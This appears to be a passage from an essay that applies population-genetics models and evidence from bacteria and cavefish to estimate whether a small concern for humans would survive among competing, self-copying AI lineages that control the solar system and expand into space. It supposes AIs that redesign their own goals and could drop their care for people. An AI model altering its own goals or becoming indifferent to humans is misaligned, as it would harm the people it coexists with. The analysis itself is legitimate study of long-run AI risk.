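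Lineages that settle far from Earth give up almost nothing, because they have no humans to guard or leave sunlight for. They might still own less than they would have if their ancestors had not waited a month, but that loss is in the past and doesn't grow. If the concern were only for the humans on Earth, the lineage living beside them would bear the whole remaining burden. If a million lineages shared that concern and one of them held the solar system, the average burden would be a millionth of what that one bore. A broader kindness of the sort Christiano describes, towards whatever weak agents exist, could make distant lineages give up resources again if they met weaker beings elsewhere.

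## How many generations it would take to remove so cheap a trait

Even a small disadvantage will eventually remove the concern for humans if it recurs in every generation, unless there are too few generations or chance prevents it. Biologists have formulas for how long this takes, which apply to anything that copies itself with variations. The AI figures below are new calculations with assumed inputs, not published results.

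### Selection on its own

The arithmetic is simplest in odds. If caring lineages hold three-quarters of all resources and uncaring ones hold a quarter, the odds on the concern are three to one. When caring lineages fall behind by a proportion *s* in each generation, the odds shrink by the same factor every time. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*, which follows two strains of bacteria competing inside fruit-fly cells, uses the formula

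*p*ₜ / *q*ₜ = (*p*₀ / *q*₀) × *ω*ᵗ

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of the two types, *t* is the number of generations, and *ω* is how fast the first type multiplies relative to the second. For a caring lineage, *ω* is 1 − *s*. When *s* is small, the odds *p*/*q* halve every ln(2)/*s* generations.

| Disadvantage per generation (*s*) | Generations for the odds to halve | Generations to fall from half of all resources to 1% |
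|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 90 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 | 115,000 |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 billion | 10 billion |

The smallest disadvantage in the table is the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth. The middle one is roughly what an AI would lose by omitting a ring of collectors along Earth's whole orbit. A 5 per cent disadvantage is close to the effect of a month's delay in every generation on an AI whose industry doubles every year.

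A selection coefficient is hard to interpret without the length of a generation. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) found that many laboratory studies report selection strength in a form that others can't compare, because they give a ratio of growth rates without saying how fast the organisms reproduced. For cells that divide in two, treating that ratio as selection per generation overstates it by a factor of 1.44. The same mistake is easy to make with AIs, and the error can be much larger. An AI that falls behind by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year and copies itself every hour has a disadvantage of only 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per generation, but its odds still take 1.5 billion years to halve.

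### Kimura's formula

In a finite population, luck can reverse what selection would do. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out the chance that a new mutant eventually takes over. Suppose *N* individuals copy themselves asexually, and the mutant's current share is *x*. Selection changes that share by an average of *sx*(1 − *x*) per generation. Chance scatters the result around the average with a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/*N*. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is common to both, so the balance between them depends only on *N* times *s*. For a mutant that starts as a single individual, the probability of taking over is

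*u* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

Kimura published the version for organisms with two copies of each gene, in which the exponent in the denominator is twice as large. He noted that his general formula also covers asexual reproduction.

The mutant here is an AI without the concern in a population where every other AI has it, and *s*, the advantage of lacking the concern, is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a population of a million, the mutant takes over with a probability of 1.0005 in a million, compared with exactly one in a million for a mutant with no advantage. Being indifferent to humans therefore improves its chances by less than 0.05%. In a population of a trillion, the probability is about one in 1.1 billion, which is still tiny but 900 times that of a mutant with no advantage.

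The concern is therefore effectively neutral in the population of a million but not in the population of a trillion. Kimura's colleague Tomoko Ohta studied the mutations that fall between these cases. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* describes her nearly neutral theory as an extension of his work, in which the effectiveness of selection depends on the balance between drift and the selection coefficient. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives rough boundaries based on the effective population size multiplied by *s*. A mutation behaves as neutral if this product is far below 1, selection determines its fate if the product is far above 10, and both drift and selection matter in between. With a disadvantage of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the product reaches 1 in an effective population of about 2.2 billion and 10 in one of about 22 billion.

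Selection is slow even when it is almost certain to eliminate the concern for humans. Suppose half of a trillion AIs care about humans and half do not. If competition never ended and nobody's goals changed, the caring half's chance of prevailing would be about one in 10¹⁹⁵, but after a million generations it would still make up 49.99 per cent of the population. With only a million AIs, the outcome would depend almost entirely on chance, and the caring half would have a 49.99 per cent chance of prevailing. One half or the other would disappear after about 1.4 million generations on average, much sooner than selection would eliminate the concern in the larger population.

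Effective population size is typically much lower than the number of individuals, as *The Case for Junk DNA* points out, and one reason is luck that has nothing to do with inherited traits. *Not Quite Lost in Translation*, which deals with errors that cells make when they build proteins, uses the formula

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + *e*²)

where *e* measures how widely reproductive success varies relative to its average. If only one AI in 450 left any successors, for reasons of pure luck, and each of those left 450, a trillion AIs would have an effective population size of about 2.2 billion. Selection against sparing Earth would then only just begin to matter. Space travel could easily produce luck of that kind, since one probe that arrives safely may found thousands of colonies and one that hits a grain of dust founds none.

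Kimura also considered selection that varies from generation to generation. Indifference to humans might give AIs a slight advantage on average, but one that varies widely, perhaps because the indifferent AIs share a reactor design that works badly in one century and well in the next. He found that if the variance of the advantage is more than twice its average, the favoured type can die out even in a very large population. In his example, a gene starts with a 1 per cent share, its average advantage is a tenth of the variance, and it takes over only about 3 per cent of the time. For an average advantage of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the variance reaches twice the average at a standard deviation of about three parts in 100,000. It is hard to imagine the relative fortunes of two AI civilisations varying by less than that.

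### Why neutral does not mean permanent

An effectively neutral concern can still disappear by drift, as in the coin toss above. Goal mutation can also remove it, even if every AI has it at the start.

Suppose that each act of copying loses the concern with probability *μ*, through an error or a redesign, and that nothing restores it. In a population of *N* AIs, about *Nμ* uncaring ones appear per generation. If the trait is neutral, each has a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over, so mutants destined to take over appear at a rate of about *μ* per generation, regardless of population size. At one loss per million copies, that is about one every million generations. Kimura's later note on the *length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant to reach fixation* puts the length of the takeover itself, in generations, at about four times the effective population size for organisms with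 two copies of each gene. For a million asexual AIs, the equivalent is about two million generations.

Once the concern has gone, population size also affects how hard it is to recover. *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution* gives the version of Kimura's formula for a mutant at a disadvantage, whose chance of taking over falls exponentially as the population grows. An AI that regained the concern in an indifferent population of a million would have almost exactly a one-in-a-million chance of taking over. In a population of a trillion, its chance would be about one in 10⁴⁰⁰. A small population could therefore recover the concern by luck if something kept recreating it, though errors are much more likely to break a particular motive than to produce one.

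*The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007) combines mutation and selection in one estimate. It concerns organisms that can adjust to a changed environment but rarely need to. The expected time until a population loses that ability depends mainly on the term

1 / (*m* + *s*/2)

where *m* is the rate at which mutations destroy the trait and *s* is the advantage of losing it. Population size has surprisingly little influence, because it enters only through its logarithm. Applied to AIs that lose the concern once in a million copies, the term comes to a million generations, and an advantage of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ hardly alters it. Selection contributes more than mutation only if copying errors and redesigns remove the concern less than about twice in ten billion copies. The term then comes to between two and four and a half billion generations.

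The same model includes rare catastrophes that kill every individual without the trait. If a population would otherwise take four billion generations to lose the trait, one such catastrophe every 200 million generations can preserve it for a very long time. So an extremely rare benefit can sustain a trait that is otherwise a slight burden. But it is hard to think of a catastrophe that would destroy only AIs indifferent to humans, other than punishment by a stronger civilisation for that indifference.

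A trait that depends on many parts is easier to break. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* (Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon, 2026) examines the ability of some bacteria to turn into dormant spores. About 5 per cent of the genome of the species studied is devoted to this ability, so mutations could disrupt it in many places. Models predict that bacteria with no use for spores would lose the ability within about 100 million generations through neutral decay alone. A concern for humans that was spread throughout an AI's network might be similarly exposed to errors, whereas a short written instruction would not be.

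AIs could copy their goals far more accurately than organisms copy genes. In organisms, selection can improve accuracy only up to a point. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* explains the usual reason, called the drift barrier. As harmful mutations become rarer, reducing them further brings less benefit, until the benefit is too small for selection to outweigh chance. An AI doesn't need selection to improve its accuracy, because it can decide to keep more backup copies. Most of *μ* therefore probably comes from changes the AI might make to its own goals, either on reflection or by mistake while redesigning itself, rather than from copying errors.

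### Traits that travel together

As in Harris's model, the concern can spread or vanish along with an unrelated improvement in the same design, because the two are copied together. Biologists call such traits linked. The calculations so far leave out this linkage.

Suppose one AI in a trillion discovers a better way to build factories, which lets its lineage grow 1 per cent faster per generation than any other. Its descendants would make up 99 per cent of the population after about 3,200 generations. Over that time, selection against sparing Earth would lower the odds that an AI had the concern by about one and a half parts in a million. Whether the concern spread to nearly every AI or nearly vanished would depend almost entirely on whether the discoverer had it. If half of the AIs cared about humans and all were equally likely to make the discovery, the two outcomes would be equally likely.

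*Genetic Draft and Quasi-Neutrality in Large Facultatively Sexual Populations* (2011) analyses this effect, in which selection on some genes drags others along. Below a critical selection coefficient, a mutation behaves as if it were neutral, because selection elsewhere in the genome pushes its share up and down too quickly for its small effect to matter. If a typical takeover lasts 3,200 generations, the critical value is very roughly one in 3,200. A disadvantage of 4 × 10⁻⁵ would then also be effectively neutral, however many AIs there were. Schiffels, Szöllösi and colleagues (2011) found something similar in genomes that never exchange parts and called it "emergent neutrality". *Genetic Diversity in the Interference Selection Limit* (Good, Walczak and colleagues, 2014) finds that once interference is common, the effects of individual mutations matter relatively little compared with how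 much overall fitness varies within the population.

When improvements are frequent, several lineages spread different ones at the same time. Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, point out that in an asexual population these lineages interfere with each other and cannot all win. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* reduces the problem to two types, each with one good version of a gene and one bad. Without further mutation or an exchange of genes, only one type can take over, and its bad version spreads too. In the same way, a lineage with an excellent reactor could win despite a slightly wasteful fondness for humans.

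There is some evidence from living things that linkage weakens selection. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* compared effective population size with a measure of how many slightly harmful mutations selection has failed to remove. Ohta's nearly neutral theory predicts that larger populations will have fewer of these mutations. The paper found no significant relationship across all the species together, but it did find the predicted one once the comparison allowed for how the species reproduce. Asexual species also had significantly more of these mutations than sexual ones.

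Linkage can also work against a trait. According to *Survival of the simplest in microbial evolution*, each additional gene in an asexual microbe makes all the others a little worse, because harmful mutations accumulate faster. This burden grows with the square of the number of genes. It can exceed the energy needed to run a gene and drive the loss of genes that the microbe doesn't strictly need. A similar burden might fall on an AI whose designers had to check every goal against every other goal whenever they changed anything, and a concern for humans would then be a greater disadvantage than the lost sunlight. But AIs can correct copying errors, and they can borrow one another's inventions without the rest of the design, so linkage would probably neither protect nor burden a trait as strongly as it does in microbes.

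If AIs came to occupy many specialised niches, a variant with a slight advantage might not spread at all. *Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities* (2025) extends Kimura's formula to communities of many competing types and finds that a mutation's benefit has to exceed a threshold before the mutation can overcome the competition. A benefit of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would presumably fall below most such thresholds.

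### Four rates to compare

Selection acts at a rate of *s* per generation, chance at one over the effective population size, and goal mutation at *μ*. None of them has much effect unless its rate is about 1/*T* or higher, where *T* is the number of generations available. Among those that are fast enough, the fastest usually determines what happens to the concern. The inputs in this table are all assumptions, and caring lineages start with half of all resources.

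| Situation | *s* | 1/*N*ₑ | *μ* | 1/*T* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate copying, 3,000 generations | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Chance typically shifts the shares by about 3 percentage points |
| Careless redesign | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Goal mutation halves the caring share every 69 generations |
| All goals copied from ten master versions | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Chance leaves only one type after about 14 generations |
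| Repeated conflict | 5 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Selection halves the odds every 14 generations |
| Hourly replacement for a trillion years | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | Selection removes the concern |

Selection against the concern for the sunlight it gives up decides the outcome only in the last case, where the population is enormous, copying is almost perfect and the contest is nearly endless. If any of these conditions is relaxed, something else acts first or selection has too little time. Competition is therefore less of a worry, but the concern could still be lost in other ways. Careless redesign would leave caring lineages with only about 18 per cent of resources after a hundred generations, and a population that copied its goals from ten master versions could lose the concern by chance much sooner.

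### How many steps the expansion needs

The number of generations is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argued that a civilisation could skip nearly all the star-to-star hops that would suggest a large number. Reaching a distant galaxy takes longer but hardly more effort than reaching a near one, because a probe coasts most of the way. They imagined self-copying machines taking Mercury apart to surround the Sun with collectors, which they estimated would take 31 years. About six hours of the Sun's output could then launch fusion-powered probes at 80 per cent of the speed of light to every galaxy reachable at that speed, about 760 million in all. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator, a machine able to build copies of itself and much else from local material. On arrival, the replicator would build its own collectors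 and launch probes to all the stars in its galaxy almost simultaneously.

In this plan, two or three generations of replicators are enough to claim nearly every star. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that, with so few generations, colonists would have far less chance to evolve the haste and waste that Hanson predicted. If selection against a slight concern for humans also had only three generations to act, with a disadvantage of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in each, it would lower the trait's odds by about one part in 700 million. Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. If large dust grains were ten times as common, colonists would have difficulty getting beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours.

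They did not design the plan for a race, and Sandberg acknowledged in *Space races* that internal competition might lead to different strategies. He considered two groups travelling from the same place to a destination 200 light-years away. The group with most of the solar system's resources travels at 83 per cent of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group travels at only 55 per cent and would take about 360 years, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first colonises nearby systems and pools their resources for a faster launch. Competition therefore adds only a few steps. On a much longer journey at half the speed of light, stopping every billion years to accelerate again extends a probe's range by 86 per cent, and even stopping continually would extend it by only 90 per cent.

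Sandberg's simplest case looks worse for a caring lineage. If two groups know each other's plans and their journeys are predictable, the richer one can send a slightly faster probe to every destination and win all of them. A group that had given up only a billionth of its resources would get nothing. But its rival's probes would arrive only slightly earlier. At about 96 per cent of the speed of light, a fractional energy increase of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ brings a probe to a galaxy a billion light-years away about ten days sooner, if we ignore the expansion of the universe. Across the Milky Way, the lead is a minute and a half. Random variation of months or years in travel time would make the winner nearly random. Sandberg adds that the richer group loses its advantage once both have reached the highest speed that dust allows, and launching then becomes a gamble.

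The number of steps would be highest if AIs always jumped to the nearest new galaxy. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts the edge of the reachable universe 16.6 billion light-years away and the nearest large galaxy outside the Milky Way's own group 6 million light-years away. He divides the first distance by the second to find how many messages a colony in that galaxy could exchange with home before cosmic expansion cut them off, and gets about 2,770. The same ratio limits the number of successive jumps of that length. If colonists also crossed each galaxy star by star before moving on, in 25,000 hops of four light-years, which is unrealistic, they would take about 70 million steps in total. With a disadvantage of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at every step, the odds on the concern would fall by 3 per cent. If leaving Earth its sunlight meant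 a disadvantage of 4 × 10⁻⁵ at every step, they would fall to practically nothing.

That larger disadvantage would not recur at every step, because colonists far from Earth would not be leaving a ring open for Earth. Olson points to a different risk, which is that an expansion in which each galaxy decides for itself to settle its neighbours can continue however much its values change. Many short jumps therefore threaten the concern more through goal mutation than through competition, since colonists can reconsider what they want at every stop.

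### The limit set by growth

An AI could copy itself millions of times at a single star, so counting only the steps between stars could miss many generations. Measuring growth instead avoids having to count copies.

For two populations that grow exponentially without affecting each other, the logarithm of the odds changes by the difference between their growth rates multiplied by the time. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses this relationship to predict how two lines of cancer cells will compete. Suppose an uncaring lineage multiplies its resources by a total factor *G*, and the concern lowers a caring lineage's growth rate by a fraction *c*. The caring lineage then grows by *G*^(1−*c*) over the same period, which multiplies its odds by

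*G*^(1−*c*) / *G* = *G*^(−*c*)

The result depends only on total growth, not on the length of the period or the number of copies, and the reachable universe limits total growth. Ord estimates that all the stars within reach emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, so an AI that began with one watt and ended with everything would grow by a factor of less than 10⁵⁰. If *c* is Earth's share of sunlight, growth by a factor of 10⁵⁰ lowers the odds by about five parts in 100 million. A caring lineage that started with half of all resources would finish with 49.999999 per cent.

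Growth by a factor of 10⁵⁰ takes only 166 doublings. With the same *c*, the odds would take 2.2 billion doublings to halve. The concern would have to slow growth by 0.6 per cent throughout the expansion to halve the odds within 166 doublings, and by 4 per cent to reduce the caring lineage from half of all resources to 1 per cent. Leaving the ring open for the entire expansion would lower the odds by about half of one per cent.

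These figures assume that *c* stays the same, but an AI that still has most of its factories on Earth gives up much more by sparing the planet. The formula can account for this by dividing growth into stages, each with its own *G* and *c*. If the concern slowed growth by 10 per cent while industry expanded a thousandfold, the odds would halve during that stage, because 1,000^(−0.1) is about one half. A single delay also acts like a stage, and one that lasts as long as resources take to double halves the odds. At Earth's share of sunlight, halving them would take 2.2 billion doublings. Competition can therefore substantially reduce the odds early on, but the universe is too small for later growth to reduce them much further.

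### When every resource has an owner

Shulman argues that the universe is finite, so lineages can compete by growing only until they have claimed all of it. The universe's size does not limit how long AIs can go on replacing one another after that.

Replacement might stop when growth stops. In one of Chevin's illustrations, two types of organism grow at different speeds but can reach the same maximum number. As the population nears that maximum, the selection coefficient falls toward zero because growth slows and the faster type loses its advantage. Sandberg assumes that AIs cannot take resources that others have claimed. An owner under attack could destroy its resources, so an invader that wanted only those resources would lose more than it gained. If he is right, the lineages would keep the shares they had when the last star was claimed.

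Suppose instead that AIs sell all the power and computing capacity in the solar system at auction every hour, and each lineage's share is proportional to its bid. A lineage that pays for Earth's sunlight has a fraction 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ less to bid. This disadvantage stays the same however short the generation, because everything is auctioned again each time. The ratio of caring to uncaring lineages' resources would halve every 176,000 years. A caring lineage would fall from half of all resources to 1 per cent in about 1.2 million years, and after ten million years the ratio would be about one to 10¹⁷. The Sun should last another five billion years, so there would be time for this to happen. These figures assume an effective population of well over 22 billion and almost no goal mutation. Otherwise, chance or redesign would probably determine whether the concern survives before selection did.

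Even yearly auctions would halve the odds only about three times before the Sun died. The disadvantage exists only because some bidders pay for Earth and others do not. If the auction excluded Earth's sunlight, or charged every bidder equally for it, a lineage would gain nothing by being indifferent, and the auctions would not select against the concern, however many were held.

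## What living organisms show about very small costs

According to the formulas of population genetics, a disadvantage of a few parts in ten billion should matter only in an enormous population that competes for a very long time. Biologists can partly check this against living organisms, because they have worked out how much energy certain traits use and studied bacteria and fish that lost abilities they no longer needed.

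### The energy a gene takes

The closest parallel in living organisms to Earth's share of the Sun's light is a single gene's share of a cell's energy. Cells power nearly everything they do with the molecule ATP, so biologists can measure a gene's total energy use in units of ATP. In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, Lynch and Marinov (2015) did this for a wide variety of species and found that a gene uses a smaller share of the cell's energy in larger cells. The share is usually large enough for selection to act on in bacteria, but usually not in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) if drift is strong.

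*The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter that draws on this work, explains how to convert energy use into a selection coefficient. A cell with a useless gene has to gather more energy before it can divide, so it divides later. If the gene takes a fraction *c* of the cell's total energy budget, the gene's selection coefficient is about 0.69 × *c* (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation* (2018) supports this link with a model of how organisms grow.

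Building a typical bacterium takes about 30 billion ATPs. Copying one letter of its DNA takes about 100, or roughly three billionths of the total. Proteins take far more. An average gene in *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, has about 2,250 protein molecules in each cell, each about 300 amino acids long. Making and replacing them takes 27 million ATPs, nearly a thousandth of the total. If a gene became useless, the selection coefficient against it would be between one in a million and one in a thousand for almost all *E. coli* genes.

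A single letter of DNA takes a share of a bacterium's energy about seven times as large as the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. The chapter estimates that free-living bacteria, with effective populations of around 100 million, can remove useless insertions as short as ten letters. Selection can act on a single letter only when the effective population approaches a billion, which seems to be the upper limit in nature. By these estimates, a disadvantage as small as Earth's share of sunlight would probably be effectively neutral in every living organism.

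Selection is much weaker in large animals. In a cell of typical size for these animals, 100,000 extra letters of DNA take only a millionth of the energy budget. Some vertebrates, including humans for much of their history, have an effective population as low as 10,000, so selection can't stop such insertions from piling up. In many multicellular species, less than 5 per cent of the DNA codes for proteins. Some eukaryotic genes have a selection coefficient of only about a billionth, which is also the share of its resources that people often say an AI would give up by sparing Earth.

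Those are calculations, but the choice of amino acids gives some evidence that selection acts on small amounts of energy. Making the amino acid tryptophan takes 71 ATPs, while making glycine takes 12. Exchanging one for the other at a single position changes the cell's energy budget by about two parts in 100,000 if the cell holds 10,000 copies of the protein, and by two parts in 100 million if it holds ten. If selection acts on such differences, the proteins that cells make most of should use amino acids that take less energy to make. In *E. coli* and another bacterium, the average amino acid in those proteins takes nearly 10 per cent less energy. The difference is 1 per cent in yeast and 3 per cent in the flour beetle. It is largest in bacteria, as the theory predicts, but it should be smaller in the beetle than in yeast, because insects generally have smaller effective populations.

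Other researchers dispute the energy figures. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* objects that Lynch and Marinov assign 23.5 ATPs to making each amino acid, at least 84 times what *E. coli* actually uses. At that rate, the bacterium would need nearly four times as much energy as it does. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, a reply to Lynch, continues the argument. Most of the difference arises because Lynch includes the energy a cell could have obtained by burning the raw materials instead of building with them, while his critics count only the ATP the cell uses.

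Selection, however, depends on a gene's share of the cell's energy budget, and that share changes much less because the critics' figures lower the estimate for the whole cell as well as for the gene. Their figures imply a total budget of about 5.8 billion ATPs per cell and a little over four ATPs per amino acid, including the energy for joining it to the protein. An average gene's proteins would then take about one part in 2,000 of the budget, compared with one part in 1,100 on Lynch's figures.

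### Abilities that bacteria stopped using

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that has kept 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks where glucose is almost the only food they can use. Each day, researchers move one per cent of every population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every lineage therefore has to compete for the whole supply again each day, as in the hourly auctions described above.

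The founding bacteria could also live on ribose, another sugar. Within 500 generations, mutants that had lost this ability had taken over seven of the 12 populations. By 2,000 generations, they made up at least 97 per cent of every population. In a thesis from Lenski's laboratory, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper (2000) set out to explain why the loss was so quick and uniform.

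Cooper isolated seven new mutants from the founding strain and competed each against its parent five times in the glucose medium. The mutants had an average advantage of 1.4 per cent. To measure the mutation rate, he counted the mutants in 56 separate cultures and estimated that about 54 cells in a million lost the ability to use ribose per generation. Ordinary mutations would hit the ribose genes at a rate of about 3.5 in a million, and most of them would do no harm. The rate was so high because a mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes kept deleting them.

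Cooper also calculated how long the mutants would take to make up half of a population. Selection alone, starting from one mutant in an effective population of 30 million, would take 1,774 generations. Mutation alone would take about 12,800 (Cooper gives 18,519, but he used a base-two logarithm instead of the natural logarithm). Together they would take 781, which fits the observed speed best. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* reports another population that lost its ribose genes while growing on glucose, and attributes the loss to both selection and mutation.

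In a few of Cooper's populations, the mutants that had lost the ability to use ribose became rarer for a while before they took over. Cooper's explanation is that other mutations, with advantages of about 10 per cent, had appeared in cells that could still use ribose. The linkage described in the previous section therefore temporarily reversed a 1.4 per cent advantage. That advantage is about 30 million times larger than the one an AI would get from Earth's sunlight.

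The mutants did equally well whether they had lost 2,000 letters of DNA or 7,000, so the energy saved on copying DNA can't explain their advantage. By the chapter's figures, losing 7,000 letters should give an advantage of only about 1.6 parts in 100,000, nearly 900 times smaller than the one observed. Putting the genes back into two mutants confirmed that losing them had helped. Cooper thought the benefit probably came from silencing the genes, but why that helped remained unclear. Adding up the resources that a trait obviously uses can therefore badly underestimate its disadvantage. Sparing Earth could likewise put an AI at a greater disadvantage than the lost sunlight suggests, if it also complicated the AI's plans in other ways.

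Ribose turned out to be unusual. Cooper's thesis also found that the bacteria got worse at using many other foods, which he tested by measuring their respiration with a dye that changes colour. Most of this decline came early, while they were adapting fastest to glucose, so he attributed it mainly to selection for mutations that helped on glucose but impaired the use of other foods. Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the dye test in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*. They found that respiration had fallen even on glucose, although the bacteria had become about 70 per cent fitter on it, so the test was evidently a poor guide to growth.

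Leiby and Marx instead measured growth directly and got different results. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria grew faster than their ancestors in 165 combinations of population and food, and slower in 99. By 50,000 generations, they grew faster in 119 and slower in 167. Of the declines, 115 were in strains that had lost part of their machinery for repairing DNA, which can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. Five of the seven such strains grew more slowly on almost every food other than glucose. The strains with normal mutation rates still grew faster in more cases (80) than they grew slower (52). Leiby and Marx concluded that random mutation, rather than selection, had caused most of the losses, with ribose among the exceptions.

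Many of the losses were also partial. In 35 of the 61 cases where a high-mutation strain could no longer grow on a food at the usual 37°C, it could grow again when Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature to 30°C. This suggests that the mutations had made proteins unstable without destroying them.

The strains with normal mutation rates are the most encouraging case here for the hope that a useless trait could last. They kept most of their spare abilities through 50,000 generations of constant competition, with ordinary cellular copying and no deliberate effort to preserve them. But some of those abilities may not have been useless. Bacteria in the flasks release acetate, and dead cells leak other nutrients, so there was more to eat than glucose. *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on the experiment, adds that cells living on glucose still have to build all their own parts, and some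 of the reactions for using other foods share steps with that process. Selection would then preserve an unused ability as long as it depended on machinery the cell was using for something else.

The experiment could not have detected selection against a trait with a disadvantage as small as 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. At 6.6 generations a day, the ratio of organisms with the trait to those without it would take about 640,000 years to halve.

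### Eyes in caves

Cave animals have lost traits that use far more energy. The Mexican tetra is a small fish with sighted populations in rivers and blind ones in caves. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, estimated that the eyes and the visual part of the brain use 15 per cent of resting metabolism in a sighted one-gram fish. The figure was 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram fish, because eyes and brain make up less of a larger body. If losing them gave a cavefish even a 5 per cent advantage, selection would determine the outcome in an effective population of just a few hundred.

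Biologists still disagree about whether selection removed the cavefish's eyes. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in their review *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, concluded that selection and neutral mutation probably both contributed. Saving energy helps only if food is hard to get, and Charles Breder, who observed these fish in their caves perhaps more than anyone, doubted that they were short of it. Cavefish embryos start to build eyes, which later degenerate, so any saving probably comes from not having to maintain them. Losing their eyes may not have been the largest saving. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that cavefish used 27 per cent less energy than surface fish because their metabolism no longer rose and fell each day.

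Evidence from another blind fish seems to weaken the energy argument. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes South American cavefish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Producing these fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy, yet the cave fish produce stronger ones on average than nearby surface fish. So food can't be very scarce in the cave, and the paper concludes that these fish probably lost their eyes through neutral mutation. A trait can therefore use a lot of energy and still disappear for another reason.

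Neutral decay also leaves many of the genes behind a lost trait intact. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes* counted broken genes for detecting light in two lineages of a blind North American fish. One lineage had 13 and the other had a different set of 25, which was 40 per cent of the genes examined. *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish* shows that the genes most exposed to decay in a pale Chinese cavefish are those that mainly affect colour, which have changed much faster than related genes with other jobs. A standard ratio, which approaches one when mutations that alter a protein accumulate unhindered, was 0.55 for the colour genes and 0.25 for the others.

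Sighted fish can keep entering caves from the surface. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, modelled how strong selection has to be for blindness to evolve anyway. AIs could similarly regain their concern for humans from an archive or another lineage. If the concern carried a disadvantage of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and more than one indifferent AI in 2.2 billion regained it in each generation, selection could not make it any rarer, although careless redesign still could.

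### How far the comparison carries over to AIs

Multiplying the selection coefficient by the effective population size puts cells and AIs on the same scale. Chance dominates when the product is far below 1, and selection dominates when it is far above 10. The AI rows use Earth's share of sunlight and assumed populations.

| Trait | *s* | Effective population | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using ribose, in Lenski's flasks | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁷ | 420,000 |
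| An average *E. coli* gene that has become useless | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁸ | 60,000 |
| One extra letter of DNA in a bacterium | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁸ | 0.2 |
| 100,000 extra letters of DNA in a vertebrate | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁴ | 0.007 |
| Sparing Earth, among a million AIs | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 0.0005 |
| Sparing Earth, among a trillion AIs | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹² | 450 |

A population of a million AIs would be like vertebrates, whose genomes are full of DNA that selection is too weak to remove, while a trillion would be more like bacteria, whose genomes carry little excess DNA. We can't infer from biology which is more likely. Larger organisms tend to have larger budgets but smaller populations, so a trait's share of the budget shrinks as the effect of chance grows. AIs need not follow that pattern, because a rich civilisation could consist of trillions of independent minds or of countless copies of one.

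Bacteria have also had far longer to lose small burdens. A lineage that divided once a day for three billion years would go through about a trillion generations. Over that time, a disadvantage of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would halve the ratio of carriers to non-carriers about 700 times. An AI civilisation's expansion would take only the 166 doublings calculated earlier. The streamlined genomes of bacteria are good evidence that selection can remove very slight burdens, but not that it could do so during an expansion into space.

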